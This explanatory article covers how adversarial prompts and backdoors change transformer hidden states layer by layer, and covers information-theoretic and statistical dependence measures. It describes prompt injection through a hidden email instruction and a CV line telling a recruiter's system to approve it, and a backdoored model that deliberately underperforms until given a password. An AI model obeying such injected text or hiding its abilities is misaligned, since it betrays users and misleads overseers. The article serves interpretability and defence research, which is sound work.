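# How adversarial inputs propagate through transformer layers, and how non-linear dependence between activations at different depths is measured

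## Hidden states, layers and adversarial inputs

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design in which a prompt passes through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. Each layer changes a long list of numbers that the model keeps for every piece of the text. An adversarial input is a prompt containing text meant to make the model act against the intention of its user, deployer or developer. One example is a request to summarise an email that, unknown to the user, contains a hidden instruction. Such text changes the numbers inside the model before it changes the answer. Researchers want to know at which layers the change appears and whether it grows or shrinks in later layers. They also need a way to measure how numbers at different layers depend on each other, since the usual correlation coefficient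 captures only linear dependence.

### From prompt to hidden state

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector whose values it learned in training. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

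Each token position has its own vector, which starts as the embedding at that position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The hidden state is the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer.

A layer works in two steps. The attention step gathers material from other token positions. The feed-forward step, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. For one token position, and leaving out the rescaling that precedes each step, the update is:

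h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector entering layer l. The attention output a(l) depends on h(l) at this position and all earlier positions, while the MLP output m(l) depends only on the sum h(l) + a(l) at this position. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), a study of the side effects of safety defences, gives the same update in one line. The addition is linear, but the functions that produce a(l) and m(l) are not, so any non-linearity in the relation between a quantity at layer 10 and the same quantity at layer 11 has to come from those two terms.

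The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per vector. Newer models are not always deeper, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one with 40 layers.

### Why a unit keeps its index

A unit is one coordinate of the hidden state, and its activation is the value it takes at one layer for one prompt. Each layer adds its outputs to the hidden state coordinate by coordinate, so the activation of unit 1,712 after layer 20 is its activation after layer 19 plus two increments. This is why it makes sense to compare a unit with itself at another depth. If each layer computed a new vector from scratch, there would be no reason to match the 1,712th coordinate of one vector with the 1,712th of the next.

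Papers use "neuron" for different things. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, call a coordinate of the residual stream a "unit" because it is not an artificial neuron. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, call the same coordinate a neuron. Meng and colleagues reserve "neuron" for the values inside the MLP, of which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 per layer.

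A fixed index does not give a unit a meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. In their terms, the stream has no privileged basis. Real models depart from this. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated a report that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, they found 20 to 60 of these outliers at a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. Those models learned just as well, and their streams no longer had a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard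 training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so favours the coordinates in which the software stores the weights. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, reporting that the effect did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

A unit is better thought of as a position in one model's hidden state than as a concept. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared independently trained transformers, from a two-layer model to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, and found that their internal coordinates differ by what looks like a random rotation. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096 units, but there is no reason to expect unit 1,712 in one to correspond to unit 1,712 in the other.

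Some recent models also change the update rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones:

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

X holds one row per stream, and F is the layer. The matrix A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output back over them, and B mixes the old streams with each other. B has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, so each stream it produces is a weighted average of the old ones. B does not mix the coordinates within a stream, so a unit keeps its index, but it now has several activations at each layer instead of one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a causal study of such models, warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) feeds each layer a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with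 weights that the model computes afresh for every token. The previous state then no longer passes on at full weight, so the built-in similarity between neighbouring layers would probably weaken. Fay and colleagues studied older, single-stream models, as did Fernando and Guitchounts.

### What the last token can show

Attention is the only step that moves information between token positions. Each unit of attention, called a head, forms a weighted average of vectors derived from the current and earlier positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the vector at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, for example by learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

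This matters because most studies of adversarial inputs record only the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Fay and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that the last token gathers the model's interpretation of the whole context. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from that position. But if two prompts end in the same token and differ only by a sentence hidden in the middle of an email, Llama 3 starts with the same vector at the last position in both cases. The MLP cannot create a difference, because its only input is the vector at that position. Attention must therefore carry any later difference to the last token, either directly or in stages, for example from the hidden sentence to a word near the end at layer 4 and from that word to the last token at layer 9.

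The model may have processed the injected sentence thoroughly at other positions even if the last token shows no difference at layer 3. A difference in the last token at layer 1 may also mean very little. The attention weights of a head normally sum to one, so any additional sentence, even a harmless one, takes weight away from the rest of the input and shifts the average.

### The activation array and three ways to slice it

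Run a set of prompts through a model, record the last token's hidden state at every layer, and the result is a three-dimensional table: prompts by layers by units. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded 1,000 passages from Wikipedia in Llama 3.1 8B. They took two readings per layer, one before attention and one before the MLP, which gives 64 depths of 4,096 units and about 262 million numbers in all. (Their "layers" are thus half-layers in the usual sense, and one of their steps covers less computation than a full one.)

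Researchers cut this array in three ways.

- **Across prompts.** Fix one unit and two layers, and let the prompt vary. Each prompt gives one point. Fernando and Guitchounts computed correlations this way, one for each unit, and also mutual information, a measure of dependence that is not limited to straight lines.
- **Across units.** Fix one prompt and two layers, and let the unit vary. Llama 3 8B then gives 4,096 points, each with a unit's activation at the one layer as its horizontal coordinate and its activation at the other layer as its vertical one. Fay and colleagues studied the shape of this scatter.
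- **Clouds of prompts.** Fix one layer and treat each prompt as a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Fay and colleagues did this too, and compared the cloud of normal prompts with the cloud of adversarial ones.

Papers use the word "correlation" for both of the first two and don't always make clear which one they mean, though the two can give completely different results. The table below gives invented activations for three units and three prompts. Each cell lists the layer 10 value, then the layer 11 value.

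| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 → 3 | 11 → 13 | 21 → 23 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 12 | 22 → 22 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 → 1 | 13 → 11 | 23 → 21 |

Within any column, the correlation between the layers is exactly −1, so the prompt that gives a unit its highest value at layer 10 gives it its lowest at layer 11. Within any row, the correlation is exactly +1, because unit C is high at both layers and unit A is low at both. The row-wise correlation reflects each unit's usual level, which stays the same across prompts, while the column-wise correlation removes that level and leaves only the response to the prompt. In a real model, outlier coordinates make the row-wise correlation more misleading, since a handful of very large units can hold it close to one regardless of how thousands of others change between layers.

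The slices also differ in how much they depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates does not change the distances between points, so the clouds of prompts would keep the same shape. But the dependence of a single unit on itself and the scatter of units within one prompt depend on the particular coordinates that training happened to produce.

### Kinds of adversarial input

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the system later processes. In a jailbreak, the user tries to bypass restrictions on the model's output, typically its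 refusals. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts during training so that a particular word or pattern later triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen.

An injection or a jailbreak changes only the text, while a backdoor also involves changed weights. A difference between prompts with and without the trigger therefore shows how the altered model responds to the trigger. This response may not resemble anything in the original model. Fay and colleagues also reverse the usual arrangement in their backdoor experiments. Their model underperforms by default, and a password in the prompt restores its abilities.

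NIST uses "poisoning" to mean interference with training. In TaskTracker, the dataset that Fay and colleagues used for prompt injection, a "poisoned" example involves no tampering with training and is an ordinary prompt whose data block contains an injected task. A "clean" example has no such task.

Prompt injection works largely because a transformer carries instructions and data in the same residual stream. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and an applicant who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. A language model only ever predicts the next token and lacks the strict boundary that a database can keep between commands and data. The applicant's line and the recruiter's instruction pass through the same embedding table and the same layers.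 If their activations differ at some depth, the model has computed that difference from the text, since nothing in the basic design labels one of them as data.

Unlike adversarial inputs, random noise is not chosen for its effect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) covers typing errors, shuffled tokens and random substitutions, and compares the random substitutions with gradient-guided edits at the same positions in the text. Matching the positions is a sensible control because it separates the effect of the tokens chosen from the effect of the number and location of the edits. Noise can also be applied directly to activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) added random numbers to the activations at one sentence, or set some activations to zero. Such a disturbance need not correspond to any prompt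 that a person could type. A hidden instruction, by contrast, is usually fluent text. It can differ from the clean prompt in length and topic as well as intent, so a comparison of clean and poisoned prompts may reflect any of these differences.

### Three meanings of "information flow"

The phrase "information flow" turns up throughout this literature, for at least three different things.

Some authors use "propagation" to mean the movement of content between token positions. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier steps in a chain of reasoning feed into later ones. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would affect the error. They do not use attention weights alone because quite different attention patterns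 can lead to the same prediction.

Fay and colleagues use "information flow" to mean the scatter of unit activations at two layers. This is a statistical relation between depths at a single token position and does not involve tracking content from one word to another.

Researchers establish causal influence by changing an activation and observing what happens downstream. In models where a safety defence had increased another risk, Meng and colleagues reset selected MLP neurons to their values from before the defence, which removed part of the increase.

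Statistical dependence between activations, causal influence between layers, and changes in the model's behavior can each occur without the others. A unit that no later layer uses will still correlate strongly with itself from layer to layer, because the residual addition carries it forward unchanged. A layer may also read unit 5 and write the result to unit 900, a causal link that comparing units with the same index would not detect. If an adversarial prompt alters the dependence between two layers, that shows a change in the activations. An intervention is needed to determine whether the change plays any part in the model following the injected instruction.

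## What theory predicts about information and perturbations across layers

Information theory and perturbation analysis both help describe how an injected sentence affects a model from one layer to the next. Information theory quantifies how much information the activations at one depth contain about the prompt or about activations at another depth, while perturbation analysis examines whether the gap between two hidden states grows or shrinks across layers.

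### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify X. H(X|Y) is the average number it takes if you already know Y. Mutual information is the difference, H(X) − H(X|Y). It is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it picks up relations that correlation misses. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often at layer 10, and its value at layer 11 is the square of its value at layer 10. The correlation between the two values is zero, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is the full entropy of the layer 11 value.

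Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation of X or Y, such as a rotation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, gave this as a reason to apply it to whole layers, because two layers with the same content in different coordinates get the same score.

By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then the mutual information I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Each layer of a plain feed-forward network computes its output from the previous layer alone, so information about the input cannot increase with depth. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that later layers cannot recover information an earlier layer has lost.

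In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies across layers only to the hidden states at all token positions taken together, because attention moves information between positions. Suppose half of a set of prompts contain an injection and all of them end in the same token. The last token's embedding then carries zero bits about whether an injection is present, although the embeddings of the whole prompt carry one bit. Attention can bring that bit to the last token at any later layer, so information at the last token can increase without violating the inequality.

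The inequality need not hold for single units either. Layer 11 might add to a unit some large quantity computed from other units, and layer 12 might subtract it. The unit's layer 10 value would then share more information with its layer 12 value than with its layer 11 value.

### Why the exact value is uninformative

A transformer computes its hidden states deterministically, so the same prompt always gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If the activations vary continuously, the state at one layer determines the state at the next to any number of decimal places. Each further digit adds about 3.3 bits, so the mutual information between the two layers is typically infinite. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) and *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) both make this point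 about the information between a network's input and its hidden layers.

Prompts, however, are sequences of tokens from a finite list, so the input is discrete and the mutual information is finite. It is still not much use, because it can be the same for every layer whatever the model has learned. For example, a thousand equally likely prompts have an entropy of just under 10 bits. If every prompt leads to a different hidden state at each layer, the mutual information between the prompt and any layer, or between any two layers, also equals that entropy.

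Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights keep the two states apart, for example those that make one attention head attend only to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one. Training does not move them into it either, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

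The guarantee has exceptions. Rounding activations to a coarse grid can merge two states, as can non-smooth activation functions or giving two tokens the same embedding. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It goes through the positions in order and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state. (It needs the states at every position, not just the last.)

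The same argument should apply to a model cut off after its first layer, since one attention step is enough to separate two prompts. The last token at layer 1 would then already contain, in the exact sense, everything about the prompt, including whether it has an injected instruction. We therefore cannot use exact mutual information to find the depth at which the injection starts to matter.

Any "information flow" that does vary between layers must come from a coarser reading of the activations. Researchers have three ways to get one.

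- **Binning.** Sort each unit's activation into intervals and keep only the interval.
- **Added noise.** Blur each activation by a random amount. If two prompts' states lie 1 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves them easy to tell apart, while noise of 10 makes them nearly indistinguishable.
- **A restricted reader.** Count only what a limited predictor, such as a linear classifier, can extract.

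These readings can violate the data processing inequality even where exact information obeys it. Suppose two units are each either −1 or 1, and a prompt is poisoned exactly when they have the same sign. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the next MLP writes the product of the two units into a third, a linear classifier can get all four right, although the product adds no information. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) showed that binned and noisy estimates can also violate the inequality, and that their values depend heavily on the bin size or noise width.

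For a single unit, the mutual information between its activations at two depths is usually finite and can differ between layers, if one models the activations as a smooth joint distribution. This is because the other 4,095 units in Llama 3 8B also affect the unit's next value, and their effect acts like noise when only that unit is measured. The mutual information still has to be estimated from a limited number of prompts, which introduces error.

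### The dispute over compression

A dispute in the late 2010s shows how much the choice of information measure can matter. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. They divided the range of each unit's output into 30 bins and tracked the binned information during training, averaging over 50 networks with different random starting weights.

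Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct labels. During the much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small samples of the data. They believed compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

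Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the compression disappeared. They explained the difference using a network with one hidden unit. As training increases the unit's incoming weight, tanh pushes nearly all its outputs towards −1 or 1, so they fall into the two outermost bins and the binned information drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins.

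Their other experiments went against the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the full dataset, which removes the randomness from the updates. Networks that didn't compress could generalise well, and a tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed. They did find a narrower kind of compression in a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell after an early rise, although total information about the input did not fall.

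Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true mutual information in the tanh networks is 12 bits throughout training, because the networks map 4,096 equally likely inputs one-to-one. When they made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards this value. The rise and fall in the earlier plots therefore came from the binning.

To get a quantity that could change, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the hidden units as part of the network, during both training and measurement. Small amounts did little harm. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors both without noise and at a noise level of 0.05, but about 2,200 at a level of 0.5. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, compression occurred, and scatter plots showed that this was because activations for inputs of the same class had moved so close together that the noise blurred them into one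 cluster. When they constrained the weights so that the units did not saturate, the compression vanished and the network generalised better.

They also disagreed with Saxe and colleagues that compression requires an activation function that flattens out at both ends. They gave examples of compression in a linear network and in one with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Compression depends on whether the points cluster. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise treats the exact information in deterministic networks as vacuous but the fall in its estimate as meaningful. Geiger's survey of about twenty studies found compression in only some of them, and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

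I think the geometric interpretation has clearly won.

 

The dispute was about how layers change during training, but the same caution applies to research on adversarial inputs, which compares the layers of a finished model. If adversarial prompts appear to "lose information" at layer 20, their hidden states may only have moved closer together relative to the size of the bins or the noise. If hidden states grow with depth while the noise stays fixed, prompts become easier to tell apart and the estimate rises, even though the hidden states contain no more information about the prompt.

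Binning also fails in large layers. Even with only two bins per unit, a hidden state with 4,096 units has 2^4096 cells. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per unit in the digit-recognition network, and nearly every one of 10,000 images still fell in its own cell, at every layer and throughout training. They saw compression only when they looked at units one at a time.

### How a small difference grows or shrinks

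Perturbation analysis avoids these problems because it works with distances. Take two prompts of the same length and stack the hidden states at all positions into one long vector, h(l) for the first prompt and h(l) + δ(l) for the second. Each layer adds some function g of its input, which combines the attention and MLP outputs. The difference after the layer is then:

δ(l+1) = δ(l) + g(h(l) + δ(l)) − g(h(l))

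For a very small difference, a first-order approximation gives:

δ(l+1) ≈ δ(l) + J(l) δ(l)

J(l) is the Jacobian of the part that layer l adds to its input, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. A difference grows by a factor of 1.2 along a direction that J(l) multiplies by 0.2, and halves along one that it multiplies by −0.5. J(l) can also turn the difference towards new directions, and it changes with the prompt, so growth at one layer need not continue at the next.

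The Lipschitz constant gives a cruder bound that holds for differences of any size. The part a layer adds to its input has constant K if its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than K times the distance between those inputs. By the triangle inequality, the layer can then multiply the difference by at most 1 + K, and the whole model can multiply it by at most the product of these factors across layers. If K is below 1, the layer also multiplies the difference by at least 1 − K.

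Small per-layer effects compound over many layers. A difference that grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer reaches about 4.8 times its initial size after 32 layers, and one that grows by a factor of 1.2 reaches about 340 times. If K is 0.05 in every layer, the final difference can be anywhere between 0.19 and 4.8 times the initial one, so even a constant this small does not determine whether the difference grows or shrinks.

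The absolute growth of a difference can also be misleading, because the hidden state usually gets longer with depth too. If the state has length 10, the difference has length 1, and both grow by 5% per layer, then after 32 layers their lengths are about 48 and 4.8, and the difference is still 10% of the state. Relative size is often more useful, because each attention and MLP step first rescales its input to a standard size. A difference of length 1 therefore has about ten times less effect on what a layer adds when the state has length 100 than when it has length 10.

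Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, used a Lipschitz bound to study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They assumed a constant K below 1 at each layer and concluded that the difference between two runs stays bounded. This assumption doesn't require every layer to contract, meaning to bring states closer together, because K covers only the added part g and their bound for each full layer is 1 + K. For example, K is 0.5 both for g(h) = −0.5h, where the layer halves every difference, and for g(h) = 0.5h, where it multiplies every difference by 1.5.

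With K just under 1, the bound after 32 layers is about 4.3 billion times the initial difference, so the conclusion that the difference stays bounded is weak. Chen and colleagues suggest that normalisation keeps K much smaller, and acknowledge elsewhere that residual connections rule out a general guarantee of contraction.

They also added noise to the image input of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 32-layer model, while leaving the text unchanged. Over 100 examples, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy hidden states fell to 0.59 around layer 18 and then partly recovered. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the distance between the states may not have shrunk during the recovery. For example, if both states grow from length 10 to length 20 while their similarity rises from 0.59 to 0.71, the distance between them increases from about 9 to about 15.

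The text tokens in this experiment had identical embeddings in both runs, but their average similarity fell to 0.71 because attention carried over differences from the image tokens. A bound applied to the text tokens alone would have stayed at zero, so the bound has to cover all positions together.

### The quasi-Lyapunov analysis

Physicists measure sensitivity to small disturbances with the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth of a tiny difference per unit of time, in the limit of infinite time. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, which is one of the signs of chaos. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted this to transformers by letting depth stand in for time. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent between layers m and n is:

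λ = (1 / (n − m)) × ln(|δ(n)| / |δ(m)|)

for a very small δ(m). Growth of 1.05 per layer corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, and growth of 1.2 to about 0.18.

Li and colleagues list the main ways a transformer differs from a classical dynamical system. Each transformer layer has its own weights, whereas a classical system applies the same rule at every step, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, whereas a classical system can run forever. Without a repeated rule and an infinite limit, a positive exponent shows only that a difference grew over certain layers for a certain prompt, not that the system is chaotic or has an attractor (a set of states towards which it settles).

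Their main experiment was also small, using a 40-layer Qwen2 model with 5,120 units and the input "Cats are animals". They changed one unit by 0.01 or 1% at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39 and measured how much each unit changed one layer later. They called a unit divergent if it changed by more than the original disturbance and convergent otherwise. Convergence dominated in the shallower layers, and divergence was pronounced in the deeper ones.

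Labelling units individually can hide growth in the state as a whole. If each of the 5,120 units changed by 0.02 times the original disturbance, every unit would count as convergent, yet the difference across all units would be 1.4 times as long as the original disturbance. The convergence in the shallower layers may therefore partly reflect one disturbance spreading over many units.

Li and colleagues also found that the hidden state's length grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9, and by about 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. In these later layers, a difference that grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer has a positive exponent but still shrinks relative to the state, to about 41% of its initial relative size over 32 layers.

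In another test, they set the 5% of activations with the smallest magnitudes to zero at every layer, and accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpreted this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But the test disturbs the model at every layer, so it shows that the model is fragile under repeated damage and provides little evidence of how a single initial difference would develop.

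### Why adversarial text needs measurement

Real adversarial text mostly falls outside these theories. A first-order approximation is accurate only for small differences, but replacing even one token swaps its whole embedding for another. An injected sentence also makes the prompt longer, so the hidden states of the original and modified prompts no longer match position by position, and there is no overall δ to start from.

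One can still compare the last tokens, but if both prompts end in the same token, their difference at the embedding is zero, so a growth factor measured from there is undefined.

Theory also doesn't settle what happens to a difference after attention has produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the last-token states of different prompts grew with depth in GPT-2 Small. But they measured absolute distances on ordinary text, and the growth may partly reflect larger hidden-state norms. To learn whether a hidden instruction is amplified or damped, researchers need to measure the distance between clean and adversarial prompts at each layer, relative to the norm of the hidden state, and compare it with the distance between harmless prompts that differ by a similar amount of text. Only experiments that change activations directly can test the separate question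 of whether later layers bring a displaced activation back.

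## Measuring non-linear dependence between two activations

Recording one unit at two layers for n prompts gives n pairs of numbers, where x is the activation at the earlier layer and y is the activation at the later one. A dependence measure reduces these pairs to a single score. Some measures also accept whole hidden states in place of x and y.

An example with five invented pairs of values shows how the measures differ. Let x be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let y = x², so that x determines y completely and y is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4.

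### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Pearson's r ranges from −1 to 1 and equals −1 or 1 only if the points lie on a straight line. In the example, the mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 2. The five products in the numerator are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4, which sum to zero, so r is 0.

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks. It is 1 for any relation that always rises and −1 for any that always falls, however curved, but it can miss relations that do both. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) gives the example of a variable spread evenly between −3 and 3, which has zero Pearson and zero Spearman correlation with its square. More data would not help either measure detect this dependence.

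The relationship between neighbouring layers is more likely to be a line with a bend than a pure parabola, because the residual addition carries x forward into y. If y is x + 0.5x² at the same five points, r is 0.86, although the squared term accounts for 26% of the variance of y. A high correlation therefore does not rule out a substantial non-linear part.

Both correlations are cheap. Pearson needs one pass through the data, and Spearman also needs a sort.

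### Distance correlation

In *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) proposed a measure that is zero only if the two variables are independent. It compares distances between prompts to see whether two prompts that are far apart in x are also unusually far apart, or unusually close, in y.

The calculation starts with a table of distances for each variable. In the example, these are:

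```
Distances in x         Distances in y
0  1  2  3  4          0  3  4  3  0
1  0  1  2  3          3  0  1  0  3
2  1  0  1  2          4  1  0  1  4
3  2  1  0  1          3  0  1  0  3
4  3  2  1  0          0  3  4  3  0
```

Next comes double centring. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. The row means for x are 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2, and the overall mean is 1.6, so the top right entry becomes 4 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = 1.6. For y, the row means are 2, 1.4, 2, 1.4 and 2, and the overall mean is 1.76. The centred tables are:

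```
A (from x)
-2.4   -0.8    0.4    1.2    1.6
-0.8   -1.2    0.0    0.8    1.2
 0.4    0.0   -0.8    0.0    0.4
 1.2    0.8    0.0   -1.2   -0.8
 1.6    1.2    0.4   -0.8   -2.4

B (from y)
-2.24   1.36   1.76   1.36  -2.24
 1.36  -1.04  -0.64  -1.04   1.36
 1.76  -0.64  -2.24  -0.64   1.76
 1.36  -1.04  -0.64  -1.04   1.36
-2.24   1.36   1.76   1.36  -2.24
```

Multiply the tables entry by entry and average the 25 products, which gives 0.448. The same average for A with itself is 1.216, and for B with itself 2.330. The distance correlation is then:

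√( 0.448 / √(1.216 × 2.330) ) = 0.52

The score lies between 0 and 1, so it does not show whether a relation is positive or negative. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either variable does not change it. Because the first step needs only distances, x and y can be vectors, including whole hidden states. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, the score is between about 0.89 and 1 times the absolute Pearson correlation, so little is lost by using it when the relation is linear. Computing time and memory grow with the square of the number of prompts.

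### Permutation tests

With five points, 0.52 is no evidence of dependence. The standard estimator is biased upwards because it includes the diagonal entries of A and B, which compare each point with itself. These entries are all negative in both tables, so their products are positive whatever the relation between x and y. The diagonal products sum to 15.04, and the other twenty products sum to −3.84.

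A permutation test shows what score to expect without any dependence:

1. Compute the measure on the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the y values, so that each x gets the y of a random prompt. This destroys the relation between x and y but keeps the distribution of each.
3. Compute the measure again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairs. With B shuffles and c such cases, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

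The y values in the example have only 30 distinct orders, so a permutation test can try them all. In 23 of them, the distance correlation is at least 0.52, the parabola's own score, which gives a p-value of 0.77. The lowest score in any order is 0.39. The root mean square over all orders is 0.65, so the parabola scores lower than a typical random order, even though x determines y exactly.

Using more prompts makes it easier to distinguish dependence from chance. If each of the five points occurs 20 times, the distance correlation of the 100 pairs is still 0.52, but the root mean square of the shuffled scores falls to 0.13. Székely and colleagues used 250 shuffles at this sample size. In 10,000 simulated tests on independent normal data, their false positive rate was 10.2%, close to the intended 10%.

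The same procedure works for every measure in this section, provided the prompts are interchangeable. If a dataset contains 50 versions of each email, shuffling individual prompts breaks up these groups and can make chance similarity look significant, so one should shuffle whole groups instead.

### Chatterjee's coefficient

A high score on most dependence measures does not mean that one variable is nearly a function of the other. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, designed a measure for this purpose. Sort the pairs by x and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th y value in that order. Without ties, the coefficient is:

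ξ(x, y) = 1 − 3 Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

If y is a smooth function of x, prompts with neighbouring x values have similar y values, so the rank differences are small and ξ is close to 1. If x and y are independent, the rank differences are large and ξ is close to 0. As the number of prompts grows, ξ approaches a limit that is 0 only if x and y are independent and 1 only if x determines y.

With ties in y, the second term becomes n Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (2 Σ lᵢ(n − lᵢ)), where rᵢ is the number of y values no larger than the i-th and lᵢ is the number no smaller. For the five-point parabola, the ranks rᵢ are 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, and the four differences sum to 8. ξ is exactly 0 because the points are too far apart for neighbours to have similar y values. With 101 evenly spaced values of x, ξ for the same parabola is 0.94. Even a straight line gives only (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for five points and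 0.97 for 101.

The coefficient is asymmetric. For x drawn evenly from a range centred on zero, ξ(x, x²) tends to 1, but the coefficient in the other direction tends to 0.25, because x² gives the size of x but not its sign. Chatterjee found a real example in Francis Galton's 1875 data on the diameters of 700 pairs of mother and daughter peas. The Pearson correlation is about 0.35. The coefficient is 0.11 for predicting daughters from mothers and 0.92 for predicting mothers from daughters, since each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter. Chatterjee attributes this to a quirk in how Galton collected or recorded the data. For a unit measured at two layers, one direction measures how well the earlier activation determines the later one, and the other measures how well the earlier activation can be recovered from the later one.

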